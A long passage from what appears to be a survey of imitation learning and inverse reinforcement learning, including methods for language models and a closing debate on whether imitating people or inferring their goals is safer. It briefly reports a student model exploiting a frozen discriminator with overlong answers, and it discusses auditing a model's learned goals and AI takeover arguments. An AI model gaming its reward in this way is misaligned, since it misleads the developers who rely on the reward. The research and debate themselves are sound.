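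*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported less success. Its version of AIRL, which reuses old practice data to save time, learned to imitate the expert ant. But when the ant's legs changed, a new policy could not learn to walk from the recovered reward. In the maze, results varied widely from run to run. The paper suggests that the exact leg lengths in Fu and colleagues' test may have made relearning easier.

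Zhang and colleagues instead offer the choice of algorithm for training the policy as the explanation. Off-policy versions of AIRL usually use soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC learns faster because it reuses data, but its entropy bonus can tie the reward to the training environment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of the TRPO algorithm that Fu and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

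They compared the two algorithms on five pairs of environments: the maze with its wall moved, two transfers to a more complicated maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice the normal length. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, while those learned with PPO transferred well, particularly when SAC then trained the new policy. This combination came close to the true reward on all five pairs. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern.

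On four standard robots, AIRL imitated the expert faster and better with SAC than with PPO, but SAC also made the recovered reward worse. Someone who compared the two only on imitation would therefore pick the wrong one for recovering a reward. The result also shows that transfer can fail either because the reward is wrong or because the algorithm used in the new environment is too weak to optimise a good one.

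### Rewards that fail on fresh policies

GAIL's reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward, kept its behaviour from every stage of training, and scored all of it with each saved discriminator. Early discriminators classified poor behaviour as the learner's, but the final ones did not and gave it a higher reward than good behaviour.

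The cause is forgetting, which Fu and colleagues also warned about in AIRL. By the end of training, GAIL's discriminator has gone a long time without training on behaviour from a poor policy. A new policy starts out poor, so the discriminator's reward steers it wrongly from the first step.

Luo and colleagues propose two repairs in their method, DARL. The first is to keep the old discriminators and average their rewards. Saving one every five rounds over 500 rounds of training gives an ensemble of about 100, some of which can still detect the mistakes a policy makes early in training.

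The second repair aims to remove information about the dynamics from the discriminator's input. Two encoder networks compress the state and action separately before passing them to the discriminator, and training penalises the encoders if their outputs help to predict the next state. Reward shaping depends on the next state, so a discriminator without that information should have difficulty learning a shaping term. Unlike AIRL's restriction, this allows the reward to depend on the action.

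To test the learned rewards, Luo and colleagues varied gravity from about half its normal strength to nearly double. They trained a new policy on each reward and measured what they call reward consistency, the proportion of policy updates for which the learned and true rewards matched on whether the policy had improved.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, states only | AIRL, states and actions | GAIL | GAIL with stored practice data |
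|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so state-only AIRL did little better than chance on three robots and clearly worse than chance on HalfCheetah, perhaps because the true reward there penalises effort. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and learned faster. They also did at least as well as a GAIL policy transferred directly, while the other learned rewards produced no useful policies.

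These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Luo and colleagues used PPO throughout, so SAC's entropy bonus cannot have distorted AIRL's reward, and PPO was strong enough to learn from the true reward in the same altered environments. The choice of algorithm matters but can't explain every failure. Zhang and colleagues did find that rewards saved at six points late in training all transferred well, so forgetting was not a serious problem in their runs.

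DARL can hide the expert's aim along with the shaping, because an expert may choose an action precisely for where it leads, and DARL hides that information. In tests on HalfCheetah, the reward stayed tied to the dynamics when the penalty was too small, while too large a penalty removed useful information. With no penalty, the reward trained a policy in the original environment but was useless in the altered ones. Choosing the right penalty would be hard without access to the true reward.

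*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) avoids the discriminator's changing reward in another way. It keeps one reward function, calculates how a small change to it would alter the f-divergence between the distributions of states that the learner and the expert visit, and adjusts the reward to shrink that divergence. A new policy can train on the resulting reward because it is a fixed function of the state, and Ni and colleagues report that it also transferred to changed dynamics. The method still relies on AIRL's assumption that the expert's reward depends only on the state.

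### Rewards that fit the recordings but miss the task

A reward can also fail without any shaping or forgetting, because the demonstrations cover too little of the space. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a point that has to reach the centre of a plane. Maximum entropy methods raise the reward along the demonstrated paths and lower it where the current learner goes, so the reward is unreliable in places that neither the demonstrations nor the learner visit. It may therefore fail to guide a new policy that starts somewhere else to the centre, even though the goal has not moved.

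Their method updates a policy using the current reward, measures how well the updated policy predicts the expert's actions, and then adjusts the reward so that the next update will predict them better. The reward only has to lead a policy to act like the expert, even if it isn't high on the demonstrations themselves, and a reward that rises smoothly towards the centre does that well. On two simulated robot tasks, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more than twice as often as those from earlier methods in the harder tests with unfamiliar starts and goals. Those tests changed the situation but not the dynamics, so they complement the maze and ant experiments.

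Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that fitting the data is the wrong target. The reward that best explains the recordings may rate an unacceptable policy as optimal. They expect this when demonstrations are few, when the environment changes, or when a human expert sees the whole scene and the learner sees only part of it. Their method, PAGAR, keeps a set 𝓡 of all rewards that explain the recordings well enough and looks for the policy that solves

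min_π max_{r∈𝓡} { max_{π′} U_r(π′) − U_r(π) },

where U_r(π) is the value of policy π under reward r. The expression in braces is the policy's regret, or how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. In practice, one policy (the protagonist) trains against a second (the antagonist), while a search looks for the reward under which the antagonist is furthest ahead.

The approach helps if some policy does fairly well under every reward in the set. It can fail if those rewards conflict. In the two-route world with a wall on the left, suppose 𝓡 contains the true reward and the shaped one, both of which fit an expert who splits evenly between the routes.

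| Policy | Regret under the true reward | Regret under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0 | 17.1 |
| Push against the wall forever | 0.9 | 0 |

The shaped reward gives up to 18 for pushing against the wall, while the true reward never exceeds 0.9, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret pushes more than 99% of the time. PAGAR guards against relying on one bad reward, but it still needs a way to exclude misleading rewards under which a policy can gain or lose a lot from the set of candidate rewards.

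### Copying the wrong cue

Copied policies also fail for reasons unrelated to changes in walls or legs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, but when it drives on its own it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A clone that cannot see the dashboard drives better because it has to rely on the road.

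They reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the learner's input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Experts tend to repeat their last action, so the clone learned to do the same and performed worse than one without the extra input. More recordings don't solve the problem, because the previous action predicts the expert's next one just as well in those. To address this, they train policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by trying the policies in the environment or asking the expert about a few chosen states.

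GAIL has some protection here because it tries out its policy during training. A learner that waits for the light would crash, and its driving would then not resemble the expert's. This helps only with cues that fail during training. If the goal is green in every training maze, neither trying out the policy nor learning a reward can show whether the expert wanted the goal or the colour.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests for this kind of mistake. In a flat simulated world, a robot pushes coloured shapes to complete tasks such as grouping them by colour. The learner sees demonstrations in one setting and is then tested in versions that each change one feature, such as the objects' positions, colours, shapes or number, or the dynamics. Most imitation research instead tests a policy in the environment that produced the demonstrations, where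 it can score well by copying them exactly.

The imitation methods that Toyer and colleagues tested, including GAIL and behavioural cloning, overfitted badly to the demonstrated setting. Standard remedies, such as training on randomly altered images, helped a policy ignore superficial visual changes, such as a change of colour. They did not help when the new setting called for substantially different behaviour, such as handling two extra blocks.

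Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, describe a related fault of adversarial methods. Because the discriminator rewards resemblance to the teacher whatever the circumstances, the learner can keep following the teacher's path after its own situation has made that path unsuitable. Their method therefore first learns a policy together with a model of how actions change the state, then adds only ten rounds of adversarial training at a low learning rate. It outscored the teacher and rival methods in five environments. They take its steadier scores as a sign of better generalisation, but this evidence is indirect, and a test in altered environments would show generalisation more clearly.

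### When other agents respond

In a game, the environment can change because another player notices the copy's weaknesses. Suppose two firms keep their prices high because each would start a price war if the other cut its prices. Recordings show only steady prices, so a learner could copy one firm's recorded behaviour perfectly without learning to retaliate, and its rival could then undercut it freely.

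Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, work out when this can happen. They assume that the experts play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They then measure how exploitable the copies are by the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating from the copied behaviour. Among their results are the following:

- If the copies match the experts' state-action occupancy exactly and the experts visit every state, the Nash gap is zero. The reason is familiar, since the occupancy then determines the whole policy.
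- If the experts leave some states unvisited, an exact match can still have a Nash gap that grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). The recordings say nothing about how to respond in those states, as with the missing price war.
- Matching only how often the players visit each state is not enough, even if they visit all of them. In one three-state game, the experts average 2/3 per step and a copy with identical state visits gets −1.

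The last result matters for methods that learn from video and compare only states. In that game, the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1−γ). When γ is 0.99, this is about 167 out of a possible 200.

In practice, a copied policy never matches the original exactly, which makes the problem worse. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient solution. This holds even when the rules and all the rewards are known.

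They do obtain a useful guarantee when each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. With n players and a cloning error of at most ε for each, the Nash gap is then at most

2nε/(1−γ)².

Here ε is the total difference in action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 40, so it is only informative when the copies are very accurate. For other games, the limit also depends on how sharply a player's best response shifts when the other players' behaviour changes slightly. Bergerault and colleagues argue that adding an entropy bonus to the game smooths these shifts.

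None of this happens with a single agent in a fixed environment, where a perfect copy never reaches a state the expert avoided. Recovering each firm's reward might let a learner work out that it should retaliate. But the recovered reward would have to be right about price wars, which the recordings never show, so the learner would need to make an assumption about the reward, for example that the firm cares only about profit.

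### One demonstration of a new task

A recovered reward can still work when a wall moves, because the goal stays where it was. If the goal moves too, the old reward is as outdated as the old policy, and the learner needs new information. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, a method that needs only one new demonstration. It trains on recordings of many related tasks, without labels identifying the task in each recording.

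PEMIRL resembles InfoGAIL, but with the latent code moved from the policy to the reward. An inference network infers a context variable m from a demonstration, and the reward network scores each step given m. An information term encourages the reward to depend on m, as InfoGAIL's does for the policy, while AIRL's structure keeps the reward separate from the current policy. For a new task, the learner infers m from one demonstration and trains on the resulting reward.

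In the test most like the moved-wall case, PEMIRL received one demonstration of an unfamiliar task, and the researchers then changed the dynamics but kept the goal. A policy conditioned on the demonstration would try to repeat it. PEMIRL inferred where the goal was and trained a policy to reach it another way, and it did better than the other imitation and IRL methods tested. The inferred context is also more informative than a code for a style of movement, because it represents what the demonstrator was trying to reach. However, it can only describe tasks with the same structure as those in training. A learner trained on point-to-point navigation could infer a new destination but not a wish to avoid a certain area.

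### Doing better than the demonstrator

To improve on poor demonstrations, a learner needs to know which of them were better. T-REX, from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), gets this from a ranking. It trains a reward network on pairs of runs so that the better run has the higher total, using

P(run j ranks above run i) = e^(R_j) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j)),

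where R_i and R_j are the total learned rewards. If R_j is higher by log 3, the model expects run j to be ranked higher 75% of the time. Training makes the given rankings as probable as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward. The method needs no recorded actions and no reinforcement learning while it fits the reward, so it also avoids IRL's expensive inner loop.

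T-REX beat its best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games, and it often more than doubled the best demonstration's score across Atari games and simulated robot tasks. It tolerated some errors in the ranking of demonstrations. It even worked when the researchers recorded another learner as it gradually improved and ranked its runs only by time.

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations relies on the trend in the rankings continuing beyond the best run. Suppose three recorded robots walk 10, 20 and 30 metres, and longer distances rank higher. A reward of 1 per metre fits this ranking, and a policy trained on it earns more by walking further than 30 metres. If the robots that walked further also used more energy, a reward for energy use may fit equally well, but it would train a policy to thrash about. The further a policy goes beyond the demonstrations, the more its success depends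 on which of these rewards the network happened to learn.

### What has to stay the same

A copied policy should generalise if the expert's action would still be right in the new environment and the policy relies on cues that still mean the same thing. Slightly shortening the agent's leg may meet these conditions, but putting a wall across the old route does not. Trying the policy first is sensible when failure would have minor consequences, because it requires no further training. Retraining GAIL in the new environment with the old recordings can help if the new body can still move through the states the expert visited. In a game against players who adapt, a copied policy is safe only if the recordings also cover how the expert would respond to them.

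A recovered reward can remain useful after larger changes to the dynamics than a copied policy can, as long as the expert's aim stays the same. This requires that all the rewards that fit the recordings lead to roughly the same behaviour in the new environment, or that the designer has good reason to rule out those that don't. AIRL rules out rewards by assuming that the aim depends only on states, which suited a maze with a fixed goal better than HalfCheetah. The learned reward must also be accurate in the states the new policy visits during training, including early on, when it performs badly. The learner also has to be able to practise in the new environment, with an algorithm that can find the behaviour that earns a high reward. Without that practice, a correct reward can still be used to rank policies, but it cannot be used to train the new gait.

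## Does the difference matter for language models?

A language model can practise as often as its developers can afford, in an environment whose rules never change. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every next token. The dynamics are known exactly, because the program adds the chosen token to the end of the text.

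Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then usually use supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that this is behavioural cloning. They also show that it minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's complete answers and the model's, so a fine-tuned model tends to spread its probability over everything the expert might write.

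### What known dynamics change

In the maze, a recovered reward was useful because someone moved a wall. That reason mostly disappears for language models, because appending a token always works the same way. A recovered reward may still be useful if the prompts change or a developer wants to use it to train another model.

Because the text records every earlier choice, a discriminator that reads complete answers can't miss a bad combination of early and late choices the way it could in the two-choice world. But AIRL's method of removing reward shaping, which lets the reward depend only on the state, doesn't work here because the state is all the text so far, including the last token. A state-only reward can therefore still contain any shaping term.

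Reward shaping doesn't change how complete answers to the same prompt compare. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the expert's log-probabilities rank those answers in the same order as the true reward. A good clone estimates these probabilities, so it is not obvious what a recovered reward could add.

Mistakes still feed back into the model's context. If a model writes a wrong number early in a calculation, it may reason correctly from that number to a wrong answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, repeats the classic argument that cloning's losses can grow with the square of the sequence length and that IRL reduces the problem. Foster and colleagues' analysis of cloning weakens the claim about quadratic growth. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that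 IRL reduces the problem. A car that drifts can steer back onto the expert's path, but a language model can only append tokens, so it can write a correction but cannot delete the mistake.

### Adding a reward to fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted an IRL method called IQLearn so that it needs only the expert's text. For each expert token, training minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ [ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′) ]²,

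where v is an estimate of how valuable the text so far is, computed from the model's own outputs. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The bracket has the form that Cao and colleagues derived for every reward that fits a policy, so the second term penalises large implied rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of what follows. Setting λ to zero gives plain fine-tuning again.

On summarising, translation and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, IQLearn performed slightly better than fine-tuning and gave more varied answers. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, against 189 for fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL, which also needed about as long again to generate samples. GAIL worked on one family of models, but only when it started from a fine-tuned model and kept some of the fine-tuning loss, and it was very hard to stabilise on the other family. Training IQLearn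 on its own text made its answers considerably more varied but barely more accurate, as one would expect if the model can't undo its mistakes.

### A discriminator that recognises the author

Sun and van der Schaar found a different problem with adversarial training. They used example answers from GPT-4 to train much smaller models. A discriminator can tell GPT-4's answers from a small model's by verbs or formatting typical of GPT-4, which have little to do with whether an answer is helpful. Rewarding the small model for these features would teach it to sound like GPT-4.

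To address this, they keep GPT-4's text out of the comparison. They fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then train a classifier to distinguish the model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so the main difference between them should be what the model learned from the demonstrations. In use, the fine-tuned model generates several answers and the classifier picks the best.

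On prompts that tested helpfulness, GPT-4 as judge preferred the picked answers to the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones 93% of the time. On harmlessness, it preferred them 68% of the time and the ordinary ones 18%. A reward model trained on human preferences did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge, which may have favoured the method. The improvement from the classifier is also odd, because a perfect classifier would output the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, and the models can already compute those probabilities.

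*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the discriminator and updated it throughout training. The method, GAD, trains a small student model on answers from GPT-5-Chat, whose internal probabilities are not available. For each prompt, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and reinforcement learning trains the student to raise the score the discriminator gives it. GPT-4o then graded the trained students' answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7 on the same prompts.

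| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The gains over fine-tuning are modest but consistent. They held on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made a student worse. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that fine-tuning had favoured copying the teacher's wording over quality.

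GAD's reward, like GAIL's, changes whenever the learner does. To reduce this, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, much as Fu, Luo and Levine did for AIRL. This raised the students' results by 1 to 2 percentage points and made the discriminator steadier.

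### Learning to reason from finished answers

Cloning is less useful when the demonstrations leave out steps the model needs to learn. A textbook, for example, may give the answer to a problem without the false starts that led to it. Modern models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and fine-tuning on the answer alone gives them no examples of that reasoning to copy. Developers usually train the reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer.

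Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replace the checking program with a critic. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles:

1. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. As the critic, it receives this answer and the expert's, in unknown order, and reasons about which is the expert's. It may also declare a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert, and the policy earns one for being mistaken for the expert. Both get a partial reward for a tie.
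4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the critic also practises on old answers.

A critic that saw one answer at a time would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and its random judgments would disrupt training. Comparing two answers and allowing ties avoids this. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of maths problems, was 41.3%. It fell to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers and to 35.4% without the old answers.

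The table compares RARO with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a true checker. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
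| Poems, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, the trained model learned to propose a combination, identify the result as too high, and try another, a search that the expert answers did not demonstrate. This also lets the model recover from a mistake by writing more, since it cannot delete earlier text. Poetry is the kind of task the method was designed for, but the evidence there depends on another model's judgements of quality.

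When the expert's reasoning is available, a reward can score each step. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic to score the tokens of a chain of reasoning. To keep the critic from simply learning to tell the expert's writing from the model's, they include the model's chains among both the good and the bad examples. The good examples are the expert's chains and the model's chains that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the model's other chains and expert chains with inserted errors.

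Despite its name, Reasoning AIRL borrows only AIRL's reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), and leaves out the policy term that AIRL builds into the discriminator. The changed labels matter more, because a critic that learns which chains are right does not have to end at 0.5 when the model writes like the expert. However, comparing final answers with the expert's is also how a program would check a school maths problem, so the method gets much of the help an answer checker would provide.

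The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three settings for each combination. On GSM8K, one model reached 85.8% when the critic scored only the end of each reasoning chain, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Fine-tuning reached 70.1%. More detailed rewards offer more guidance in principle, but each misjudged token adds noise to training.

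*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference solution to measure progress. It extracts intermediate results from the solution and rewards a model each time it reaches another of them. A model that reaches the final answer gets full credit for all of them, even if it took a different route, whereas a method that matched visit counts would penalise the difference. If every token counted as an intermediate result, the method would approximate imitation, while counting only the final answer would give ordinary reinforcement learning. On maths problems that the model almost never solved, rewarding progress led to improvement, but rewarding only the final answer did not. The method assumes that someone knows the goal and can check it, so it uses the demonstration to speed up learning and does not need to infer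 what the expert wanted.

### Why would a detour through a reward help?

In most of these experiments, a model trained or guided by a learned reward beat one that learned directly from the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask how this is possible when the reward is learned from the same data. Processing data can lose information but cannot add any. Text that the model generates for practice adds no new evidence either, because the learned reward scores that text.

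They study preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, and argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the language model on that reward. A shorter procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the choices in one step.

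Swamy and colleagues prove that training a policy on a learned reward model should give the same result as fitting the policy directly to people's preferences, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training finds the optimum. Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B three times in four. The reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, and a policy trained on that score, with an entropy bonus, writes A three times as often as B. Fitting the policy directly gives the same odds.

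In practice, the longer procedure worked better for training models to summarise online posts. Both procedures used DPO as the optimiser. In the longer one, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this beat training directly on the human choices by about 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of data tested.

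They then tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. The advantage remained when all the data came from one model, so it did not depend on the reward model making better use of varied data. Both methods used the same penalty for straying from the starting model, so a difference in how far they let the model stray could not explain the result.

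The remaining explanation is that judging can be simpler than generating. Their example is a maze, where a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every square. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they could represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward produces a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under it. Li, Zhou and Zhang's result on imitation follows the same logic, because practice reduces the number of demonstrations needed only when there are fewer plausible rewards than policies.

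A policy's log-probabilities can be treated as a reward, but learning them is as hard as learning the policy, because they include the expected consequences of each token, as the unrestricted AIRL reward does. In the experiments, a reward model that scored whole summaries predicted withheld preferences better than one built from token probabilities.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, the advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. It disappeared when they replaced human preference with a score for how many words match a particular reference summary in order. A judge needs to know the reference text to apply that score, and anyone who knows the text can write it out.

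These are good tests because the theory could have failed them. They are not conclusive, since a two-word summary also leaves less room for any method to improve, and the models were small. RARO's results fit this pattern. It came within 3.3 points of the true checker on Countdown, where answers are trivial to check, but fell 8.7 points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger for tasks that need long-range planning, such as those given to AI agents.

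If they are right, a learned reward can improve training just by being simple, whether or not it matches what the expert wanted.

### Recovered objectives or training signals?

The easiest use of a reward is choosing among a few finished answers, and most of these rewards work for this. Using RARO's critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%. Fanconi and colleagues' rewards improved the choice among 16 answers in 26 of 27 cases. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IQLearn's implied reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, while the reward implied by plain fine-tuning had no correlation. For GSM8K the correlation was only 0.17, and consistent correlations required some practice data.

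Fanconi and colleagues' rewards can also help locate mistakes. When they changed one number or operation in a correct chain of reasoning, one model's reward fell most sharply within one token of the change 66% of the time, compared with 12% expected by chance. The training data also included deliberately damaged chains, so natural errors may be harder to locate.

Heavy optimisation is a tougher test, because it pushes the policy towards answers that the reward overrates. When Ye and colleagues trained a student against a frozen discriminator, after about 300 steps it was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's, because the discriminator gave long answers higher scores. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was updated throughout. If the frozen discriminator had captured what made the teacher's answers good, freezing it should have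 done little harm. Fanconi and colleagues' critic is also updated during training, yet in some runs its reward rose while accuracy on new problems did not.

Transfer to another model works better, at least for choosing answers. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards built on two other models to choose among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. In all 18 combinations of reward and task, this beat choosing at random by 1.9 to 13 percentage points, even when the reward came from a different dataset. A reward learned from medical reasoning that also helps with school maths probably reflects something general about sound reasoning. These tests involved no further training, so they don't show whether a new policy trained on the rewards would learn to exploit them.

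### Reading a model's goals from its output

IRL can also treat the language model as the expert and ask what its training rewarded. RLHF usually penalises a model for straying from a reference model π_ref. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt x.

If training triples the odds of a polite answer over a rude one and β is 0.1, the polite answer's reward was higher by 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11. Anyone with access to the models from before and after training could calculate this difference for any pair of answers, if training had reached its optimum. But a list of scores would not yet describe a goal, and an outside auditor may have only the text, without access to the models.

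In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether IRL could recover a reward they already knew. They used RLHF to make small models less toxic, collected text from before and after this training, and fitted a reward that scored the later, non-toxic text above the earlier, toxic text. The recovered reward was up to 85% accurate at predicting human judgements of toxicity. On toxicity tests, new models trained on it performed about as well as, or better than, those trained on the original reward, so the recovered reward could guide at least one round of optimisation.

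It was less good at ranking sentences by how toxic they were. In a simplified trial with single adjectives, it identified 90% of the non-toxic sentences, but its ranking agreed only moderately with the true one (a Kendall correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The larger limitation is that Joselowitz and colleagues directed the method towards toxicity by choosing pairs that differed in it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which pairs to choose.

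Many rewards also fit the same text. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as evidence accumulates, and then checks the inferred reward by using it in RLHF. If the distribution is wide, the auditor at least knows that the text so far is not enough to identify the reward. More text of the same kind may not help, because two goals that lead to the same answers on every prompt tested will fit equally well.

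## Is it safer to imitate people or to infer what they want?

Human behaviour is even harder to explain than a language model's text, because people make mistakes. An AI system that acts on people's behalf could avoid explaining it by copying what they do, or it could try to work out what they want and pursue that, perhaps better than they can. Which it should do is an old question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the debate consists of arguments and theorems, and the few experiments mainly test what happens when a system optimises a slightly wrong reward.

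### The case for a copycat

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat's main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. It also doesn't need a theory of human error, because nobody has to say which of the user's choices were mistakes. If the user picks the worse of two options 30% of the time, so does the copycat.

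Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply similar reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, but its training pushes it to be indistinguishable from one. The argument assumes that the imitator copies people accurately, and it covers only extinction. An accurate imitator might still lie and steal, as people do.

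The drawback of imitation is that it limits performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator does only as well as its source, though it can gain something by acting faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a model to predict more capable people than any in its data, but this still limits it to what some conceivable human could do. Christiano suggests imitating a person who has help from other AI systems. The InfoGAIL driving experiments are consistent with a limit, since the car outdrove the human only with the help of a hand-written reward. Cohen and Hutter do not dispute the limit. It makes imitation less useful, and it becomes a safety problem if it leads developers to choose a more capable but riskier method.

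### An imitator that cannot keep up

Christiano's main objection to imitation concerns a learner that can't do everything the human can. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. We want it to stack them slowly. Because the person never does that, a robot that fails every time is more similar to the person, by many measures, than one that stacks the blocks slowly.

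GAIL's measure of mismatch, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is one of them. If each attempt counts as a fast success, a slow success or a failure, the divergences from the person's behaviour are as follows.

| Robot's behaviour | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0.69 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.66 |
| Always fails | 0.59 |

Behavioural cloning has the same fault, because its training gives no credit for behaviour that is missing from the recordings. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not apply here, since it assumes that the imitator can match the person it copies. Dropping blocks does no harm, but a surgical robot that could copy only a surgeon's slips would injure patients.

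The result depends on treating slow and fast stacking as unrelated. A discriminator that ignored speed would accept the slow robot, but someone would have to know in advance that speed didn't matter. Inferring a reward needs a similar assumption. If the reward depends only on whether the blocks end up stacked, the softened optimiser model assigns success a reward log 19, or about 2.9, higher than failure, and a robot trained on that reward stacks slowly. Christiano considers this kind of maximisation a sensible fallback but would like to avoid some of its risks.

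In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes changing the demonstrations instead, through a game based on generative adversarial networks:

1. The human performs the task and, without failing at it, tries to look like the AI system.
2. The AI system tries to look like the human.
3. An evaluator, in the role of the discriminator, guesses which is which.

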